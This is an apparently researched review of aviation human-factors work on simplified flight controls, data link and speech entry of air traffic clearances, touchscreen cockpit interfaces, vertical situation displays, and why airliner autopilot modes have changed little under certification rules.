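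The only results in the 2016 paper come from the earlier experiment with 24 pilots. Schutte and colleagues say the next steps are to build the full design and test it with pilots and non-pilots, but no such test is known.

### EZ-Fly

NASA Langley had begun a separate effort in the late 1980s for people who could not yet fly. In a conventional aeroplane, moving the stick sideways makes the aircraft roll until the pilot centres the stick. The pilot then has to manage the bank, the nose and the power to get the desired turn. With Langley's EZ-Fly, the pilot uses the controls to command the result directly, and computers work out how to achieve it.

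Goodrich and colleagues describe a simulator study of this kind of control by Stewart. All seven novices in the study took off, flew a circuit and landed on their first attempt, without training and with no view outside above 200 feet. The American manufacturer Raytheon later tested the system in a Beechcraft Bonanza.

Duerksen and Martos (2020), in *EZ-Fly Prime Concept Demonstrator Flown on Variable Stability Navion*, report on the next version, which they developed for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They installed it in a Ryan Navion, a light aeroplane whose computers could change how it handled. The controls worked as follows:

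| Control | What it commands | What happens when the pilot lets go |
|---|---|---|
| Stick forward or back | The angle of climb or descent | The aircraft holds its altitude |
| Stick left or right | The rate of turn | The aircraft flies straight |
| Speed lever | Airspeed | The aircraft keeps the selected speed |

The evaluator had no rudder controls because the computer coordinated the turns. A pilot who became disoriented could let go of the stick, and the aircraft would return to straight and level flight.

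This feature made long climbs tiring because the pilot had to keep pulling against a spring. The team added a button that locks the stick in place for a climb or descent, and bumping the stick releases it. Experienced pilots asked for a similar lock for turns, but the team refused because the benefit was small and a second lock might confuse people. Pressing the button for less than a quarter of a second releases the stick to the centre, and holding it longer lets the pilot choose a new position.

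Most of the evaluators had little or no flying experience. According to AVweb's *EZ-FLY*, a larger aim of the project was to see how untrained people would react to simplified controls. Duerksen and Martos write that all of them could fly confidently in less than an hour, including turns at 45 degrees of bank, though some were timid at first. A few then tried the Navion's ordinary handling and strongly preferred EZ-Fly.

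The result is impressive for an hour in a real aircraft, but the report does not give the number of evaluators or any measure of how accurately they flew, and a safety pilot sat beside them. The tests excluded takeoff and landing and used a single flight plan that the team had written into the software. By then the aircraft had flown 132 hours, mostly to test and adjust the system.

Airline pilots might find it less attractive. In the earlier Bonanza flights, very experienced pilots had to work harder on an approach with EZ-Fly than with normal controls. When a gust tipped the wing, they corrected it out of habit, although the computer was already doing so. This commanded a turn, which they then had to undo. Non-pilots ignored the gusts and had an easier time.

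### Aircraft that hover

Many electric air taxis take off vertically and then fly on wings. Conventional controls for such an aircraft do different things at different speeds, so designers have taken up simplified controls. Martos and Duerksen (2026), in *Recommended FAA Rules for a Generic, Remotely Piloted, Powered-Lift Vehicle*, describe the control scheme in the F-35B, a fighter that can land vertically.

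| Control | In forward flight | In the hover |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle lever | Acceleration | Forward speed |
| Stick forward or back | How quickly the flight path bends up or down | Rate of climb or descent |
| Stick left or right | Rate of roll | Sideways speed |
| Pedals | Sideslip | Rate of turn |

Centring the stick after a roll keeps the aircraft banked in forward flight, but stops its sideways movement in the hover. The F-35B's scheme is easier to learn than earlier ones, but what the controls do now depends on the aircraft's speed. In the team's previous experiment with such controls, the lever that switched between commanding acceleration and commanding speed was the hardest to teach, so the team made it command speed throughout and displayed the current control mode at the top of the pilot's screen.

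EZ-Fly is supposed to respond the same way at any speed. In the version for aircraft that can hover, the pilot turns a steering wheel to turn, pulls or pushes it to climb or descend, and sets the speed with a thumb wheel. Small differences between speeds remain in this version. With the wheel centred, the aircraft holds its heading in the hover but its track over the ground at higher speed, and the two differ in a crosswind.

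Martos and Duerksen compared the two designs in a simulated ground station for a battery-powered aircraft. Three licensed pilots, with 315 to 7,600 hours of experience, used a version of the F-35B's controls and an autopilot. Three people with no flying experience used EZ-Fly. Both groups flew an instrument approach and dealt with battery failures. The novices flew more safely and precisely than the pilots and handled the emergencies more successfully.

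The novices' results can't be credited to the controls alone, because their system responded to a failure by choosing a flight plan and landing the aircraft itself. The team had checked beforehand that nothing the operator did would interfere. The licensed pilots had to recognise the failure and choose the right response in an unfamiliar type of aircraft. The comparison, with only three people on each side, mostly shows that automating the emergency response worked better than briefly training pilots to handle it.

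Martos and Duerksen say nobody has put EZ-Fly into production partly because there is no way to get a licence to fly it. Hobby drones and some ultralights, which need no pilot's licence, already use similar controls. AOPA's *Easier to fly?* describes one of the simpler steps under way in light aeroplanes, Airhart Assist, which has a stick and a power lever but no pedals.

Ali (2016), in *Automotive-Inspired Inceptors and Control Laws Designed for Simplified Piloted Flight*, kept the modes visible in a simulator design with a car's steering wheel and a gear lever. The lever had a position for each of six modes, including takeoff, climb and approach. A pilot could see or feel the lever's position, but had to remember to move it.

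### Modes that the pilot cannot see

Duerksen and Martos write that with EZ-Fly there is no such thing as "selecting the wrong mode of operation". Like Honeywell's similar claim, this is true of the buttons but not of everything the aircraft does. If the aircraft is pointing at a waypoint when the pilot centres the stick, it follows the flight plan, including later turns. Otherwise, it flies straight on. The display shows which of the two it is doing, so the pilot still has an annunciation to read.

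Palmer's problem of the cancelled level-off also partly remains. EZ-Fly always captures a selected altitude unless the pilot overrides the capture by moving the stick forward or back, so a pilot who tried to soften the level-off could cancel it by accident. The consequences should be milder, because the aircraft would level off when the pilot let go, though perhaps at the wrong altitude.

The controls also change near the limits of safe flight. Moving the stick sideways normally commands a rate of turn, but it commands a bank angle once the aircraft reaches its maximum bank. Other protections can override the pilot to prevent a stall, excessive speed or a collision with the ground.

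One test flight showed how confusing this can be. The Navion's airspeed sensor began to read 10 to 15 knots too high, and events followed in this order:

1. The crew selected 80 knots, the minimum speed, in level flight.
2. The computer reduced power to bring the indicated speed down to 80, which meant an actual speed of about 65.
3. At that speed the wing was close to a stall, so the stall protection overrode the command for level flight and the aircraft began to descend.
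4. In the descent the indicated speed rose to 85 knots. The computer took this as too fast and kept the power low.
5. The altimeter unwound slowly, with the word HOLD beside it.

Two of the crew knew the system very well, but nobody recognised the fault. HOLD indicated what the stick was commanding rather than what the aircraft was doing, much as the lights on a conventional panel show what the pilot has selected. On the same flight, the aircraft sank slightly below the minimum height set for an imaginary ground while the stall, bank and terrain protections competed.

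Duerksen and Martos draw some reassurance from this, because the protections took priority in the right order, which kept the aircraft from stalling. A separate terrain protection system with the power to overrule the others would have pulled the nose up and caused a stall. The Navion was a research aircraft with no backup sensors. They argue that a certified version should detect its own faults and carry on safely without the pilot's help, since pilots cannot realistically diagnose such an integrated system and sometimes cause accidents by trying. It might then need only one status message, showing the number of flights left before maintenance.

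They also defend protections that work unnoticed. The Bonanza's protections took control abruptly and then gave it back, so the flight was safe but erratic when novices kept pushing against the limits. The Navion's were so smooth that pilots usually did not know they had reached a limit. This is fine when a pilot has asked for the steepest possible climb and gets it. But on the flight with the faulty sensor, the crew had asked for level flight, and they might have realized sooner that they were not getting it if the protection had been more noticeable.

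Backup sensors would help if only one sensor was wrong, but Duerksen and Martos acknowledge that false data is much harder to detect than missing data. Until a system can reliably detect false data, there is a good case for telling the pilot whenever a protection overrides a command.

Another answer, from NASA's haptic designs, is to let the pilot feel the intervention. In the 2016 proposal, the stick would push forward as the aircraft approached a stall. The 2011 system might not have done this, because its protection came from the inner control computers, which acted on the stick's position. Even a push on the stick would only have given the Navion's crew another clue, in addition to the warning sound that went off several times during the flight.

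A failure of the flight computers would be more serious. Goodrich and colleagues note that the fly-by-wire systems in certified civil aircraft can all revert to something close to direct control of the bare airframe. Airline pilots train for this, but for someone who had learned only simplified controls, the stick would suddenly work differently. Martos and Duerksen would leave out the basic mode, arguing that for many new aircraft it would be harder to fly and no more reliable. Pilots would then not face that change, but the simplified system would have to keep working through every plausible failure. Goodrich and colleagues called building and certifying such a system a major technical challenge.

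## Entering controllers' instructions by data link, touchscreen and speech

Even with simplified controls, pilots still have to hear a controller's clearance, remember it and turn it into commands. Data link removes some of this work. The controller sends the clearance as a digital text message, and on suitably equipped aircraft the crew can load parts of it directly into the flight management system (FMS). Newer projects try to do the same with clearances that controllers speak over the radio. Typing mistakes were the most common cause in Vakil's incident reports, so there is much to gain from reducing manual entry.

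### From the controller's message to the aircraft

*AIRHILT* (2025), which describes a testbed for detecting conflicts between aircraft, sets out the usual procedure. The controller gives an instruction, the pilot reads it back, the controller corrects any mistake in the readback, and the pilot carries it out. Automatic loading adds steps, and a misunderstanding can occur at each one.

| Step | What can go wrong | Who could catch it |
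|---|---|---|
| Receive | The pilot or the software mishears a word, or takes a clearance meant for another aircraft | The controller, from the readback |
| Interpret | The software takes "two seven zero" as a heading when it was a flight level | A pilot who compares the proposed change with the message |
| Show the change | The display leaves out a restriction | A pilot who also reads the text |
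| Accept or reject | The pilot accepts without checking | The other pilot |
| Execute | Only part of the clearance loads, or the mode that would follow it is not engaged | Either pilot, from the flight mode annunciator and the map |
| Confirm | The reply confirms the message but not what is in the computer | The controller, once the aircraft visibly does something else |

When pilots type a clearance themselves, the readback and the entry come from the same understanding, so a controller who corrects the readback usually corrects the entry too. Software that interprets the radio call separately removes this check. A pilot could correctly read back a heading of 270 while the software proposed 210, and the controller would have no way of knowing.

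Some errors occur before the message reaches the cockpit. SKYbrary's *FANS CPDLC* (2022), a safety alert, describes a crew over the ocean who had asked to climb to flight level 360 and then saw a clearance that the controller's ground system had apparently never issued. The message matched what the crew expected, so checking it more carefully would not have helped.

### Six pilots and three kinds of clearance

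Chandra (1989), in *An Evaluation of Automation for Flight Path Management in Transport Category Aircraft*, an MIT master's thesis, compared three ways of receiving a change of route. Six Boeing 757/767 pilots flew a simulator around Denver and used each in turn:

- **Voice:** the pilot wrote the clearance down, read it back and typed it into the control display unit (CDU).
- **Text:** the clearance appeared on the CDU. The pilot pressed a key to accept it, then typed in the change.
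- **Graphical:** the same text appeared, but the computer had already loaded the new route and drawn it on the map as a dashed line. The pilot accepted it and put it into effect with a single key.

The graphical method was by far the fastest. Pilots using it finished the whole change sooner than they could enter even the first urgent part with the other methods. Most of the saving came from not typing, since the time pilots took to understand the clearance did not differ significantly between methods. They also reported a lower workload with the graphical method and rated it 9.0 out of 10, compared with about 5.3 for each of the others. When pilots had to retype a text clearance, it was no faster than voice.

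Chandra had made about a third of the clearances unacceptable. Some, for example, led into a thunderstorm or to an airport in the wrong city.

| Unacceptable clearances | Voice | Text | Graphical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed before accepting | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Noticed afterwards | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| Never noticed | 1 | 3 | 4 |

With the graphical method, pilots caught more of the bad clearances early but also missed more of them altogether. Chandra concluded that automatic loading had not compromised awareness, but the numbers are too small to show whether it had. Some pilots always checked the paper charts before accepting a loaded route, some accepted first and checked later, and some never checked.

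The speed advantage may be somewhat inflated. The simulated CDU used an ordinary computer keyboard and needed two steps instead of one to select a line, which slowed typing.

### Whether loading a route weakens checking

In Chandra's experiment, only the voice method required a readback and only the graphical one loaded the route, so we cannot tell which difference affected checking. Hahn and Hansman (1992) varied these features separately in *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*. Nine airline pilots flew descents towards cities in the northeastern United States, and the experimenters recorded their responses to 163 faulty clearances.

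Pilots eventually noticed 96% of the clearances that led into bad weather, but only 55% of those with routing errors. The 55% excludes 28 apparently illogical detours because they turned out to be ambiguous. Controllers around New York send aircraft on so many detours that one pilot said crews there "expect anything".

Loading seemed to help pilots catch the routing errors. They caught 64% when the computer entered the route and 42% when they typed it themselves. Hahn and Hansman suggest that typing took attention away from checking whether the clearance made sense. There were too few cases to rule out chance, and the simulator's unfamiliar keyboard may have made typing more distracting than it is in an aircraft.

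Drawing the route had a clearer effect. When the new route appeared on the map, pilots immediately spotted every clearance into bad weather, because the map also showed the weather radar. With text or voice, they immediately spotted only about half, though they caught nearly all the rest later. A map is less useful when it doesn't show the conflicting information. In one scenario, a controller sent the aircraft to the starting point for Baltimore's runway 28 while clearing it to land on runway 33 Left. A line to that point would have looked reasonable to a pilot who did not check the chart.

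Crews may be less likely to detect a wrong element in a message when they load it than when they type it, according to a 1996 thesis by Logsdon cited by Martin, Dulchinos and colleagues (2013) in *An Investigation of Flight Deck Data Link in the Terminal Area*. In their own NASA experiment, ten Boeing 747-400 crews flew into San Francisco with a mixture of voice and data link clearances. The crews took longer to acknowledge messages they could load than messages they could not, which does not suggest that they accepted the loadable ones casually. The crews may have been checking more carefully, as Martin and colleagues propose, or they may have been working out which parts would load.

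The second explanation also points to a risk that the computer and the mode control panel will be set to stop a climb at different altitudes. On the 747-400, only some route clearances had a "load" prompt, and often only part of the message would load. The settings can still differ if the computer takes the route from a message but the crew has to set the altitude on the panel.

Loading seems to help when the map shows the conflict, but its effect on other errors is uncertain. These experiments probably made pilots more alert than usual. Two of every five clearances in Hahn and Hansman's scenarios were faulty, whereas Chandra's pilots estimated that 5 to 10% of clearances in real life were unacceptable. A pilot who has accepted several hundred correct messages in a row may check the next one less closely.

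### Time and attention

Data link is slow for urgent instructions. Crews in the San Francisco experiment took an average of 34.2 seconds to acknowledge a data link message and 4.0 seconds to acknowledge a spoken one. By the stated definition, these times include the controller's own transmission, and 4.0 seconds looks too short for that, but the gap is large either way. Part of the gap comes from crew procedure. At some airlines the monitoring pilot reads the message aloud and waits for the flying pilot to agree, and at others both pilots read a printed copy and then discuss it. Some of the delay is worthwhile because these checks are useful.

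Written messages produced fewer communication errors than spoken ones, but crews still had more trouble with clearances that took effect later, such as "At BOLDR, reduce speed to 250", whether they heard or read them.

The layout of the screens also affects how long a check takes. In *Performance Study of Flight Deck Interface Systems*, another MIT thesis, Fan (1999) had 24 students handle data link messages on four simulated layouts. For simple messages the layout made little difference. The hardest task was comparing a route in a controller's message with the one in the FMS. With a single screen this took nearly 40 seconds, and many participants copied the message onto paper because they could not see both routes at once. A small extra display cut the time to just under 30 seconds, and two full screens cut it to less than half the single-screen time.

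Participants answered about 92% of these route comparisons correctly with the single screen and about 90% with the small extra display, and accuracy did not differ significantly among the layouts. Only six of the students had any flying experience, so the times are a poor guide to how quickly airline crews would respond. But the result suggests that a pilot under time pressure is more likely to compare two routes if both are in view.

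Checking data link messages can distract pilots from what the aircraft is doing, even when the interface makes errors easy to correct. In Honeywell's own test of a data link interface on the CDU, reported in *Design and Evaluation of a Controller-Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC) Interface* (Fugedy, Letsu-Dake and colleagues, 2009), four pilots flew a simulated trip from Albuquerque to Phoenix. The overall error rate was 8.7%. Pilots caught and corrected every error except missed altitude callouts, the announcements they are supposed to make as the aircraft passes certain heights. They missed 14% of these callouts, and the researchers estimated that the pilots spent about 45% of the flight looking down at the CDU.

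### NLR's touchscreen controls

Pilots set a new heading, speed or altitude on the mode control panel but check it on another display. The Dutch laboratory NLR tried to put both tasks on one touchscreen. Its *Innovative cockpit touch screen HMI design using Direct Manipulation* (2018) describes three successive designs.

The first put a wheel on the screen beside each scale. Seven pilots tried it in a fixed simulator and found the wheels too sensitive for setting an exact value. Most of the pilots turned the altitude wheel the wrong way at first.

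The second used arrows. When the pilot touched the aircraft symbol on the map, an arrow appeared, with its direction showing the selected heading and its length the selected speed. The pilot could change both at once by dragging the tip. Another arrow, on a side view of the flight, set the altitude and the rate of climb or descent, and showed how far ahead the aircraft would level off. Pilots liked seeing the level-off point, which the knobs do not show.

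The ten airline crews in NLR's simulator trial used this second design, along with the runway and alternate airport functions. NLR reports these average times:

| Task | Conventional controls | Touchscreen |
|---|---|---|
| Enter a descent from flight level 180 to 140 | 5.05 seconds | 10.25 seconds |
| Change the landing runway | 9.21 seconds | 7.37 seconds |
| Choose an alternate airport and create a route to it | 61.89 seconds | 11.81 seconds |

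The alternate airport function saved the most time because it replaced about 35 inputs with about four.

The crews flew in light and severe turbulence. The level of turbulence had no meaningful effect on how long the descent entry took or how many inputs it needed. The flying pilots rated their workload higher with the touchscreen at both levels. NLR nevertheless concluded that severe turbulence made the design's disadvantages worse, and pilots said the touchscreen was difficult to operate in turbulence. Perhaps they made the entry just as quickly but with more effort, though a single descent instruction is a limited test.

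Clearances with several parts caused more trouble. To enter a change of heading, speed and altitude, pilots had to use both the map and the side view, and they tended to forget the instruction before they had finished. When the knobs are between the pilots, each can see the other reach for the altitude knob. In the trials, the monitoring pilot could not easily see what the flying pilot was entering, so NLR added a copy of the inputs to the other screen while the trials were under way.

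The arrows also had a flaw in how new values took effect. The controls disappeared when the pilot stopped adjusting them, and the aircraft took up the new values after a short delay. Some pilots lost track of what they had done and wanted a way to undo it. The third design set each value separately and added buttons to accept or cancel, but the project ended before pilots could test it.

### Turning radio speech into a proposed change

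Collins Aerospace, an American avionics company, has built an experimental flight deck that carries out most of the chain from spoken words. RTX's *Taking autonomy to new heights*, an article by its parent company, describes a demonstration in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, by the engineer and pilot Dave Gribble:

1. A simulated controller gives Gribble a new route and altitude over the radio.
2. Speech recognition software displays the clearance in the style of a data link message.
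3. Gribble can send an automated confirmation or speak the reply himself. He sends the automated one.
4. The system offers a matching route, which he can select before starting the climb.

Collins has demonstrated the flight deck more than 70 times since 2024 and hired about 30 pilots to test it. According to Gribble, the pilots particularly like that it reduces their workload and detects communication errors. RTX gives no accuracy figures.

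The choice in step 3 affects who can catch a mistake. If the automated reply repeats what the software understood, the controller can hear a wrong altitude and correct it. If the pilot replies from memory, the controller can check only what the pilot heard, and the pilot has to notice any error on the screen. In the demonstration, the reply also went out before the pilot selected the route, so the pilot would have had to contact the controller again about a problem visible only on the map.

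Language models can help interpret controllers' instructions. *ASTRA* (2026) describes a simulator for training controllers in which software plays the pilots. Given "Singapore 123, climb five thousand feet", the software first uses keywords to find likely command types, such as CLIMB_TO. A language model then extracts the values and any conditions. Taken literally, the words could also mean "climb by 5,000 feet", so the software must choose the right command as well as extract the right number. A mistake that would spoil a training exercise could put a real aircraft at the wrong altitude.

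Other recent work, including *SCOPE* (2026) and *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026), uses language models to check pilots' readbacks. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* has a model judge each readback by the type of error and the risk. In one of its examples, a pilot says "ehm" before repeating a descent clearance, and the model is supposed to treat the hesitation as harmless. A system like this could catch a pilot's mistake that the controller misses.

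Speech researchers usually report a word error rate, the proportion of words the software gets wrong. *AIRHILT* notes that this rate fell substantially after researchers trained OpenAI's Whisper model on simulated and synthetic air traffic speech. Live radio is harder to transcribe because of noise, clipped transmissions and many accents. Word error rate also counts a misheard "ehm" the same as a misheard "270", and it understates how often a clearance contains an error. If each of the 11 words in "Air France two one three, turn right heading two seven zero" has an independent 2% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98¹¹, or about 20%. Software that knows the callsigns nearby and the permitted phrases would correct many of these errors, so the figure that matters is the share of clearances still wrong after interpretation.

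### How many wrong entries would get through

A rough estimate needs two rates:

undetected wrong entries = share of clearances misread × share of misreadings the pilot misses

As far as is known, neither has been measured for a speech system in an airliner, so the table uses figures from the data link experiments. In the San Francisco study, 57 of 920 messages (6.2%) involved a communication error. The shares that pilots missed come from Hahn and Hansman. Pilots missed 58% of routing errors when typing and 36% when the computer loaded the route. With graphical clearances, they missed 9% of all planted errors.

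| Case | Share misread | Share missed | Wrong entries per 1,000 clearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew types a misunderstood clearance | 6.2% | 58% | 36 |
| Speech system, errors as subtle as the routing errors | 1% (assumed) | 36% | 3.6 |
| Speech system, errors as obvious as the average planted error | 1% (assumed) | 9% | 0.9 |

The figure in the first row is certainly too high for ordinary flying, because Martin and colleagues counted slips in conversation, many of which the other pilot or the controller would have corrected before anyone typed anything. The figure is therefore not evidence that speech entry would be safer than typing.

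In the other rows, the rate of wrong entries depends heavily on the pilot's check. The San Francisco crews received about 16 clearances in each 35-minute arrival. At that rate, 3.6 wrong entries per 1,000 clearances means about one wrong entry every 17 arrivals, and 0.9 per 1,000 means about one every 69. To limit wrong entries to one per 1,000 arrivals with the subtler errors, the software could misread no more than about one clearance in 5,800. An effective check by the controller would allow the software a higher error rate.

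The shares of bad clearances that Hahn and Hansman's pilots missed could overstate or understate how often pilots would miss speech-recognition errors. Those pilots had to recognise that a correctly delivered clearance was a bad one, whereas a pilot who has just heard "flight level two four zero" may easily spot 340 on the screen. But software is likely to confuse words that also sound alike to people, so the pilot may have misheard the same number. Multiplying the software's average error rate by the pilots' average miss rate assumes that clearances that are hard for the software to recognise are no harder than usual for the pilot to check, which is probably too optimistic on a noisy frequency.

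## What reached airliners, and whether mode errors declined

Apart from data link, the vertical situation display has spread furthest of the ideas from these designs. It shows a side view of the flight path, usually below the map. *An Integrated Display for Vertical Situation Awareness in Commercial Transport Airplanes* (1986) proposed one because the selected altitude, the flight path angle and related information were scattered around the cockpit. Ten years later Vakil built a prototype at MIT, with NASA funding, specifically to reduce mode confusion.

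### The side view, as tested and as delivered

Vakil's prototype named the current mode and the next one in a bar along the top. Below the bar, a magenta line showed the stored path and a green line showed where the automation would take the aircraft. The software drew the green line in stages, extending the present path until it met a target, such as the altitude set on the mode control panel, then working out what the automation would do from there. It also checked whether the aircraft was gaining or losing speed fast enough to trigger a speed protection and, if so, bent the line to match.

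Eight airline pilots watched a simulated flight while the researcher operated the controls. They pressed a button and spoke up when they noticed a problem, while an unrelated tracking task kept them busy. A third of the scenarios contained no problem. Each pilot saw seven kinds of problem both with and without the display, in different airspace each time.

| Problem | Average effect of the display | Confidence level |
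|---|---|---|
| Climb too steep to sustain, leading to low-speed protection | Noticed 61 seconds sooner | 95% |
| Descent too steep, leading to high-speed protection | Noticed 40 seconds sooner | 95% |
| Ground transmitter for the approach path fails | Noticed 17 seconds sooner | 80% |
| Tailwind pushes the aircraft off its VNAV path | Noticed 5 seconds sooner | Not significant |
| Flaps lowered too early, causing a sudden climb | Noticed 1 second later | Not significant |
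| Level-off cancelled by a change to vertical speed | 46 feet less deviation | Not significant |
| Wrong altitude set on the panel | 117 feet more deviation | Not significant |

In the two scenarios with large gains, a controller had asked for more than the aircraft could do. The display calculated when a speed protection would activate, which pilots otherwise had to estimate. It helped much less when another instrument already showed what pilots needed to know. For the cancelled level-off, pilots watched the altimeter, and some caught the wrong altitude by watching the researcher turn the knob.

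Two of the pilots' comments were a good guide to what manufacturers later built. The pilots had little interest in the text showing whether pitch or thrust was controlling speed, which was the distinction at the centre of Hutchins's design. Six of the eight also wanted the display to show terrain.

Boeing delivered a vertical situation display for the 737 in January 2003, and promoted it and two other new functions as ways to reduce delays and make crews more efficient. Later that year Boeing described the display as a clear view of the aircraft's "current and predicted flight path". Airbus put one on the A380. Learmount reported that the A380's taller screens left room below the map for the vertical path, the terrain and a slice through the weather radar picture.

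The safety case for the display was about accidents in general. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a US partnership of government and industry, wanted the display in all new airliner designs where feasible. It budgeted about $70,000 to get the manufacturers to agree, which mostly meant sending letters and waiting for replies. According to SKYbrary's *SE085* (2022), Airbus, Boeing, Embraer and Bombardier agreed.

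The display that entered service differs somewhat from the one Vakil tested. On the 737, the line ahead of the aircraft symbol extends the present angle of climb or descent. If an aircraft is climbing towards a forgotten restriction, the line continues straight until the level-off begins, so the crew still has to spot the conflict. *Information Management on the Flight Deck of Highly Automated Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), a study for the FAA, mentions terrain, waypoints and recommended approach speeds in its description of the 787's version, but no forecast of mode changes. Vakil's two large gains came from that forecast. The five-minute path predictions that NASA later tested at Langley are closer to Vakil's prototype than the production displays are.

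Display space is also limited. On the 787, the pilot flying typically uses a full-size map with a full side view below it. The pilot monitoring usually has a half-size map, which leaves room for engine data and alerts but compresses the side view, even though that pilot's main job is to check the flight path.

Researchers are still working on the vertical situation display. Van Geel, Borst and colleagues designed and evaluated a version that reflects changes in aircraft configuration, such as lowering the flaps (*Design and Evaluation of Vertical Situation Display Reflecting Aircraft Configuration Changes*, 2025).

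### Two generations of cockpit

Sarter's study compares the Boeing 737-500, which entered service in 1990, with the 787, which followed in 2011. She made the comparison with an airline pilot who had flown and taught on both, using about 7,500 pages of manuals.

| | 737-500 | 787 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a mode | Panel with buttons for heading select, LNAV, VNAV, level change, altitude hold, vertical speed and approach | A similar panel with almost the same modes; level change has become flight level change |
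| Reading the mode | Abbreviations above the attitude display | Abbreviations above the main flight display |
| Altitude and rate of climb | Separate round dials | Scales on the main flight display |
| Side view of the path | None | Below the map |
| Entering a route | Physical CDU | The same kind of pages on a larger screen, with a keypad, a touchpad and a help window for entry errors |
| Approach button | Works only with a radio beam (ILS) | Works with many kinds of approach |
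| A controller's data link message | No equivalent | A switch transfers the speed or altitude to the panel |

The autopilot modes changed very little in the twenty-one years between the 737-500 and the 787, although most of what surrounds them did change. A 737-500 pilot would recognise nearly every button on the 787's autopilot panel.

The approach button is the main exception. To fly a satellite-based approach on the 737-500, a pilot selects LNAV and VNAV, while on the 787 the pilot presses the same button as for a radio-beam approach. Integrated Approach Navigation, which Boeing delivered with the 737's side view in 2003, works on the same principle. Airbus' equivalent, the FMS Landing System, makes approaches without a vertical radio beam look and work like those with one. *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026), an Airbus brochure for airlines, reports that approaches without a vertical beam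 make up 10% of landings but account for over 85% of accidents in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. These functions let pilots fly different types of approach with one procedure, and Boeing's unused redesign would have done much the same for manoeuvres throughout the flight.

Some changes took information away. When the 737's autopilot adjusts the trim, a large wheel beside the pilots turns, but the 787 has no wheel and trims silently. Pilots can also rearrange the newer screens, so they may have to search for information that used to have a fixed place.

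Sarter's comparison of the Airbus A320 and A350 is less reliable because the researchers had no official manuals for either aircraft. The A350 adds a side view and replaces the A320's CDUs with a keyboard and cursor.

### Why the modes stayed the same

Mumaw blames economics, citing certification risk, training costs, and manufacturers' wish for new aircraft to share a type rating with existing ones. A type rating is the qualification a pilot needs for each kind of airliner.

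There is good evidence that keeping cockpits similar is worth money. According to Airbus, an A340 pilot could convert to the A380 in seven to eight days because the layout stayed as close as possible to its standard cockpit. *Avionics for a Colossus* (Avionics Magazine, 2000) quotes Airbus calling similar cockpits "a powerful advantage" and gives the example of a Cathay Pacific pilot who might fly an A340 from Paris to Hong Kong, an A330 around the region and an A340 back to Paris. Investigators for the US House transportation committee found in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the 737 MAX turned out to require simulator training.

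But manufacturers did change other parts of the cockpit despite commonality, even though certification and training for those changes also cost money. FlightGlobal called the A380's cockpit the first major update of the one Airbus had introduced on the A320 in 1988, and the 787 gained electronic checklists, diagrams of the aircraft's systems and a head-up display for each pilot.

The difference may be that airlines can see the benefit of head-up displays. Alaska Airlines fitted them across its newer 737s, and its chief pilot said in Boeing's announcement that they let flights depart in poor visibility that would otherwise have disrupted the schedule. Clearer autopilot modes don't make those departures possible. If they shorten training, the airline saves money only once it has enough pilots who never learned the old system.

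Low cost does not guarantee wide adoption either. The FMS Landing System usually takes less than five hours to install and requires no full simulator training, yet in 2026 only 17% of A320-family aircraft and 17% of A330s had it. Some of the others may lack the necessary hardware, so these figures probably understate airlines' interest.

Safety is another reason to keep an old interface. During the transition to a new one, pilots' old habits could cause the kind of error the redesign was meant to prevent. The risk would be greater for someone like the Cathay Pacific pilot in the magazine's example, who changes aircraft twice within days. None of the trials described so far followed pilots through such a transition.

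Manufacturers could also reasonably doubt that the new designs worked. *Integrating Rigorous Qualitative Methods into the Design and Evaluation of Safety-Critical Systems* (Dubus, Brock and Mackay, 2024) reports that Boeing tested its redesigned interface on 17 pilots, who performed tasks and answered questions about the automation's behaviour. The MD-11 annunciator was tested on 27 pilots and the MIT display on eight, while Hutchins's interface never got a full trial. Dubus and colleagues also note that pilots' answers after the flight suggested they were less aware of the situation with NLR's touchscreen than with conventional controls. As Mumaw says, a few redesigns did well in tests, but those tests were weak grounds for replacing a panel that crews use on every flight.

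The two explanations reinforce each other. A large trial of a new interface, including the transition from the old one, would be expensive, and a manufacturer has little reason to pay for it if commonality already makes the design hard to sell.

### What the rules ask for

Regulators could have changed this calculation by requiring clearer mode displays. The FAA's 1996 human factors report, written with Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities, was the first broad official review of the problem. According to Learmount, the causes it identified included unsuitable cockpit design, a lack of criteria for judging designs and too little evaluation of how people performed with them. The report could only recommend changes, but two later design rules addressed some of these causes.

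| Measure | What it asks of a mode display |
|---|---|
| FAA human factors report, 1996 | Recommendations only |
| Flight guidance standard, section 25.1329, revised in 2006 | It must show the current mode, any armed modes, and automatic changes of mode. The position of a switch does not count as an indication. |
| FAA guidance on that standard | It should draw attention to a newly engaged mode and clearly show when a speed protection stays active |
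| Crew error rule, section 25.1302, in force in Europe from 2007 and the US from 2013 | The equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously, make the effects of the crew's actions clear where safety depends on it, and help the crew manage errors that can reasonably be expected |

Rosenkrans notes that the 2006 revision was the first since 1964. Under it, manufacturers should consider specific past mistakes, such as confusing the speed and heading knobs because they felt alike, or changing modes by touching a switch that moved too easily. In 2007, for example, a DC-9 first officer was cleaning the autopilot panel with a wet wipe and knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold. The aircraft began a slow climb that neither pilot noticed until an alert sounded.

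The crew error rule goes further, because a display can list every mode correctly and still leave the aircraft's behaviour hard to predict. The rule grew out of work that FlightGlobal described while regulators were still drafting guidelines. Under the new process, designers would have to analyse the mistakes pilots might make with new equipment, and psychologists would join the certification teams. The Fairchild 728JET was expected to be the first aircraft to go through this process, but its manufacturer became insolvent in 2002 and the aircraft never flew.

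Neither rule requires a side view, plain-language modes or a forecast of the next mode change. Both apply to new designs and major changes, so an annunciator that regulators have already approved can stay in production for decades. After the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress set a deadline for modern crew alerting systems on newly certified airliners. In 2022 it lifted the deadline for the last two versions of the MAX, on condition that Boeing add other safety features. That law concerned warnings rather than modes, but it shows how strongly the argument for keeping a family of aircraft alike can influence lawmakers.

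For aircraft already in service, the official response has mostly been procedures. CAST called for guidelines to eliminate mode confusion on new types, and for a study of whether they could be applied to existing ones. But SKYbrary's *SE030* (2022) records a separate request that US airlines adopt agreed policies on mode awareness. RASG-PA's *Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects of Flight Deck Automation* (2022), an advisory from a regional safety group for the Americas, includes a sample automation policy for airlines.

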